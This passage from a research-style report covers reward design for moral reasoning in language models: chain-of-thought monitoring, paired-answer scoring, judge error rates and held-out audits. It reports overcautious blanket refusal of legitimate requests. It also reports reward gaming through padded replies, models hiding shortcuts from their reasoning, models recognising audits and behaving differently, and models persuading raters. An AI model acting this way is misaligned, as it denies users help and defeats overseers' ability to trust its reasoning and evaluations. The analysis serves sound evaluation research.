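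Another approach leaves the reasoning text ungraded. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) kept the usual reward for correct answers but changed which parts of an attempt the model learned from. In their most consistent method, only the chain of thought directly contributed to the model's updates. A model trained this way on ordinary mathematics followed wrong hints about as often as a normally trained one, but it kept acknowledging them, while the normally trained model did so less and less. In a programming task, several of their methods made shortcuts visible in the reasoning without making them less common.

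### What users read and what overseers read

Developers have more reason to reward the explanation that accompanies an answer than the private chain of thought behind it, because users rely on the explanation and raters can judge it simply as an argument. Anthropic's training on well-argued advice used only such visible explanations. *MoReBench* proposes training reasoning with its rubrics, which carries more risk if the training extends to private chains of thought.

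OpenAI argues that private reasoning is useful to overseers because it does not have to meet the standards set for answers, such as being helpful and harmless. When the company asked models follow-up questions about their conduct, monitors got more information from the models' new reasoning and answers together than from the answers alone. This suggests that the models were less forthcoming in their answers than in their private reasoning. If a developer held the reasoning to the same standards as the answers, monitors could lose that extra information.

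Hiding private reasoning from graders may not fully protect it, however, because training on answers can also change how a model reasons. Redwood Research suspects that such training has affected the reasoning of Anthropic's models more than the accidental grading did, partly because the models do not sharply separate their thinking from their answers. Habits can also carry over from earlier models. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from previous models, in a chain going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer who rewards only the reply to the daughter would still need to test whether the private reasoning had become less informative.

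## Designing the rating task

A developer who rewards only a model's visible replies must still decide what raters should look for in them. The main difficulty is that a model can imitate moral reasoning that plays no part in its answer. Haas and colleagues described this facsimile problem in *Nature* in February 2026.

The remedy is to ask questions that an imitator would get wrong, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where one of the paper's co-authors teaches philosophy. Well-known test questions are unsuitable because models have in effect memorised them along with the commentary. The questions should be unfamiliar and work against a model's ability to guess what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, presumably because a model relying on resemblance would treat the case as incest.

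Researchers would also reword each question and change its format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They would change the facts of each case too, including some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Failing such a test shows that a model doesn't respond properly to reasons, but a model that passes could still fail another.

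### What altered questions have found

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority tested models on prepared scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features, so the models did not have to identify those features themselves.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on cases that make the morally relevant features easy to spot. In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 published cases by listing the relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and saying what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs, and the models did as well as the lay people or better on all five tasks. The second experiment used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant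 features with irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features.

The reversal was modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score implies that its list of features would beat the lay person's about 41% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-4o in the first experiment. Two features of the design may also have contributed. The researchers picked the best human response to each case, and GPT-4o, which did not fall behind, had rewritten the new cases. Raters scored professional philosophers no higher than lay people, so either the philosophers reasoned no better about these cases or the raters couldn't tell.

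All six models are also old now. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. But it says the best way to see this is to talk to a capable model about moral problems, and the facsimile problem undermines that kind of evidence.

Irrelevant material can also change a model's judgement. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed 60 short stories and pictures, such as an account of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. After unpleasant stories, Llama-3.2-3B was on average over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Neutral stories also lowered this model's score, and unpleasant ones lowered it by only about 10 points more,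 so most of the drop came from adding any story at all.

GPT-4.1 was steadier than the three small models, and its judgements of other people's conduct did not shift significantly. Letting models reason first reduced the effect in clear-cut cases. Telling them to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and the effect grew in two models. Some of the stories may not have been wholly irrelevant. Qwen3-4B reasoned that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which is sensible when predicting an action but a poor reason for choosing one. Shaw and colleagues accept that irrelevance is partly a matter of judgement.

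Rewording a scenario can be enough to change a model's moral judgment. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the models' ratings then matched people's ratings significantly less well. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gave nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three workplace dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak before the legal review was finished. Each dilemma had five wordings at five levels of stakes, and the study sampled 100 decisions from each combination. At one level of stakes, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action changed by 99 percentage points depending on the wording. For eight of the nine models, rewording changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one comparison.

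These are worst cases, and the researchers built the dilemmas to have two defensible answers, so a small change could reverse a model's answer. The same models usually responded to rising stakes in an orderly way. As the price of an upgrade for a confused elderly customer rose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending it 96% of the time to 2%. A model can evidently respond to both a relevant fact and the wording of the question, so a test needs to vary both.

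A model can also discuss a relevant fact without changing its answer. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, although they engaged with the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5% of cases. A rubric might give them credit for that engagement. However, the refusal rate needs to be compared with the rate for the same requests under fair rules, because a model that refused 98% of those would be showing some sensitivity to the difference.

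### Scoring pairs of answers

A rating task can use the same method. The developer asks a model a question, asks it again with one thing changed, and shows raters the two answers side by side. The raters decide only whether the advice differs in substance. Nobody tells them what changed in the question or whether it should have mattered. The model's score is

score = share of relevant changes that alter the advice − share of irrelevant changes that alter the advice

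The table gives an invented example with three models. In the original question, the daughter wants to read her mother's messages secretly, and all three models advise against it.

| Change to the question | Relevant? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother has asked for help with her messages | Yes | Same | Different | Different |
| Her mother gave written permission before she fell ill | Yes | Same | Different | Same |
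| A court has put the daughter in charge of her mother's affairs | Yes | Same | Same | Different |
| She wants to read the messages with her mother, not secretly | Yes | Same | Different | Different |
| Her mother is 81, not 79 | No | Same | Same | Different |
| The same facts appear in other words | No | Same | Different | Different |
| The calls come on Mondays, not Tuesdays | No | Same | Same | Same |
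| An unrelated story about a foul smell comes first | No | Same | Same | Different |

Model A refuses everything and scores 0 − 0 = 0. Model B scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Model C responds to as many relevant changes as Model B, but also to three of the four irrelevant ones, so it scores 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Without the irrelevant changes, Model C would score the same as Model B.

Four changes of each kind are far too few. For a model like B, a developer would need about 150 of each to estimate the score to within 0.1. Some answers would also differ by chance even if the question stayed the same. Libert and colleagues needed 10,500 decisions per model for just three dilemmas, which a program could read automatically. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human judgement, paying people to read that many answers would cost over $10,000 per model. The developer also has to keep the randomness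 in the model's word choice fixed. In a separate test about insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules between 5.3% and 53.3% of the time, depending on that setting.

People will disagree about which changes are relevant. For example, a court order may give the daughter control of her mother's money but not her messages. A panel should settle such questions before anyone sees the answers. It should also record which way each change ought to move the advice, because otherwise a model that refused only after the mother had consented would score well. The developer can leave out changes that divide the panel, but the test then covers only the less controversial part of morality. Haas and colleagues accept that no clever test can solve this, since norms vary between cultures, and suggest that each culture may need its own evaluations.

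A model could still learn to pass by memorising the alterations. After enough training pairs, it might follow a more elaborate rule, such as helping whenever a question mentions permission. A question where the permission comes from the daughter's brother would expose this. Developers would have to keep inventing such cases as models learned the old ones.

### How a judge's errors reach the reward

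Even a well-designed question gives a poor reward if the judge answers it badly. The planted-fault study by Mittal and Arike provides realistic error rates. On single steps, o4-mini had a detection rate of 92.0% and a false positive rate of 10.4%. On whole solutions, the rates were 94.2% and 40.4%. The table applies both pairs of rates to 1,000 texts, of which 100 are faulty. A text earns a reward of 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if the judge flags it.

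| Judge's task | Faulty texts flagged | Sound texts flagged | Flags that are right | Average reward, sound | Average reward, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 92 of 100 | 94 of 900 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Whole solution | 94 of 100 | 364 of 900 | 21% | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The gap between the two average rewards is the model's incentive to write sound text. It equals the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.82 for the first judge and 0.54 for the second. The second judge catches slightly more faults, but the incentive it creates is a third smaller. Its verdicts are also noisier, so a developer would need about four times as many to measure the gap with the same precision.

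Training methods that compare replies within a group add a further problem. If a model wrote 16 sound replies to a question, the second judge would flag about six. Under the formula DeepSeek used, each flagged reply would have an advantage of about −1.29 and each of the other ten about 0.77, so training would favour some replies over others that were just as good.

These updates would largely cancel out over many questions if the false alarms were random, but not if the judge were biased. Suppose it wrongly flagged 60.8% of short sound replies and 20% of long ones, or 40.4% overall if half were short. Padding a short, sound reply would then raise its average reward from 0.39 to 0.80. That is about three-quarters of what the model would gain by turning a faulty reply into a sound one, and padding is much easier to learn.

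The same error rates shrink the score for pairs of answers. If raters notice a real difference in advice with probability d and report an imaginary one with probability f, then

measured score = true score × (d − f)

Model B's true score of 0.50 would be measured as 0.41 with the first judge's error rates and 0.27 with the second's. The formula holds only if raters make mistakes at the same rates on both kinds of pairs, so they shouldn't know which changes are supposed to matter. If they reported nonexistent differences in 30% of the relevant pairs and 10% of the irrelevant ones, Model A would score 0.20 even though it refuses everything.

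These error rates come from mathematics, so the rates for moral advice could be quite different.

### Narrow questions for raters

The same judge raised false alarms about four times as often on whole solutions as on single steps, partly because whole solutions are longer. People also disagree on broad questions. In two experiments by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 72% of raters in one and 73% in the other agreed with the majority about which response was better. With roughly ten raters per comparison, that average would be about 62% if raters chose at random.

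Broad questions also leave more room for prejudice. *A moral Turing test*, a series of experiments published by Google DeepMind, found that people agreed less with moral judgements they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them. Length, typos and first-person pronouns also swayed them. They identified the source less than 75% of the time, so they were often suspicious of the wrong text. Raters who only decide whether two answers give different advice have less reason to rely on such cues, and hiding the source removes an obvious one.

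Narrow questions create more work, since rating each step of a 13-step solution takes 13 judgements instead of one. They also miss problems nobody thought to ask about, such as a reply that changes its advice for the right reason but is cruel to the daughter. A model can also learn to change only what raters compare. If they compare only the recommendations, it could tell the daughter that she may help with the messages but give instructions too vague to follow.

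### Items with known answers

A developer can measure how often raters are wrong by mixing in control items, whose correct answers are known. Mittal and Arike did this by also giving the judges the undamaged solutions. Without those, DeepSeek-V3.1 would have seemed the best judge of single steps because it caught the most faults, but it also flagged 29.6% of sound steps. All three judges caught 79.8% of the planted faults, which suggests that most of the faults were clear enough to find.

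Control items have to be hard enough that careless raters fail them. Kilov and colleagues ended their surveys with an attention check in which they told people to select the second of two options. Nobody failed it in either experiment, yet the researchers excluded 13 people for choosing the same side every time.

Useful control pairs would include two answers that give the same advice in different words, two that give plainly opposite advice, and replies from a model trained to refuse every request about phones. If one item in ten is a control, the developer pays for about 11% more ratings. Even then, individual raters are hard to assess, because someone who reports a difference in 5 of 50 pairs with identical advice could have a true error rate from about 4% to 21%.

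Controls test only the raters, and only on cases clear enough to have a known answer. Raters might do well on them and still approve bad replies from a model that has learned to persuade people, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. The developer should therefore have an expert examine some recent replies from the model in training at length, and use those as controls too. This is slow, and the developer has to repeat it as the model changes.

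### More than one instrument

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that tests of moral competence give different results for the same models because they use different definitions of it. When RIET Lab tested whether 12 leading models could apply a moral principle to a case, the models scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the output format and the framing of the task. Similarly, the classifiers that counted acknowledged hints gave different counts for the same text.

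A developer should therefore use at least two instruments and report them separately, since an average would hide the most informative results. An expert rubric and the score for pairs of answers work well together. If a model does well on the rubric but scores near zero on the pairs, it probably writes good arguments that don't influence its advice. The opposite result suggests that the model responds to reasons but explains itself badly.

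Each instrument needs its own items, raters and controls, and someone has to investigate when the results conflict. Two instruments can also share a weakness. If both consist of short written dilemmas from users, a model could do well on both and still behave badly when it acts through software tools, so at least one instrument should test the model's actions.

### Audits kept out of training

Anthropic's training on test-like situations reduced misconduct in the tests but not in a wider audit, so a test used as a reward shouldn't also be the final check. Libert and colleagues recommend using their measures only for evaluation, at least for now. In the chemical leak case, several models scored well by making the same choice however high the stakes were. A model trained on such scores might learn to follow rules rigidly, with a list of exceptions, though the researchers haven't tested this.

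The score for pairs of answers carries a similar risk, so the developer should reserve some alterations for an audit and never use them in the reward. These should differ from the training pairs in subject and format as well as wording. If the training pairs concern phones, the audit could include the question about the mother's post or give the model access to her email. A large gap between the training and audit scores would suggest that the model had learned the training pairs.

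Reserved audits keep good material out of training, and the developer has to replace items that leak or become familiar. Their scores also become less reliable if the developer uses them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the audit score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest-scoring version will score about 0.09 too high on average, even though none of the versions trained on the audit. A second audit, run only on the chosen version, would correct this.

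A model could still pass if its learned rules happened to cover the audit questions, or if it recognised the audit and behaved differently elsewhere. Recent Claude models raise the possibility that they are being tested, and do so more often than Mythos 5 did. Audit questions adapted from real requests, with the users' permission, would be harder to recognise than invented ones. They would also contain the irrelevant detail that most tests leave out, but someone would have to work out which facts in each request were relevant.
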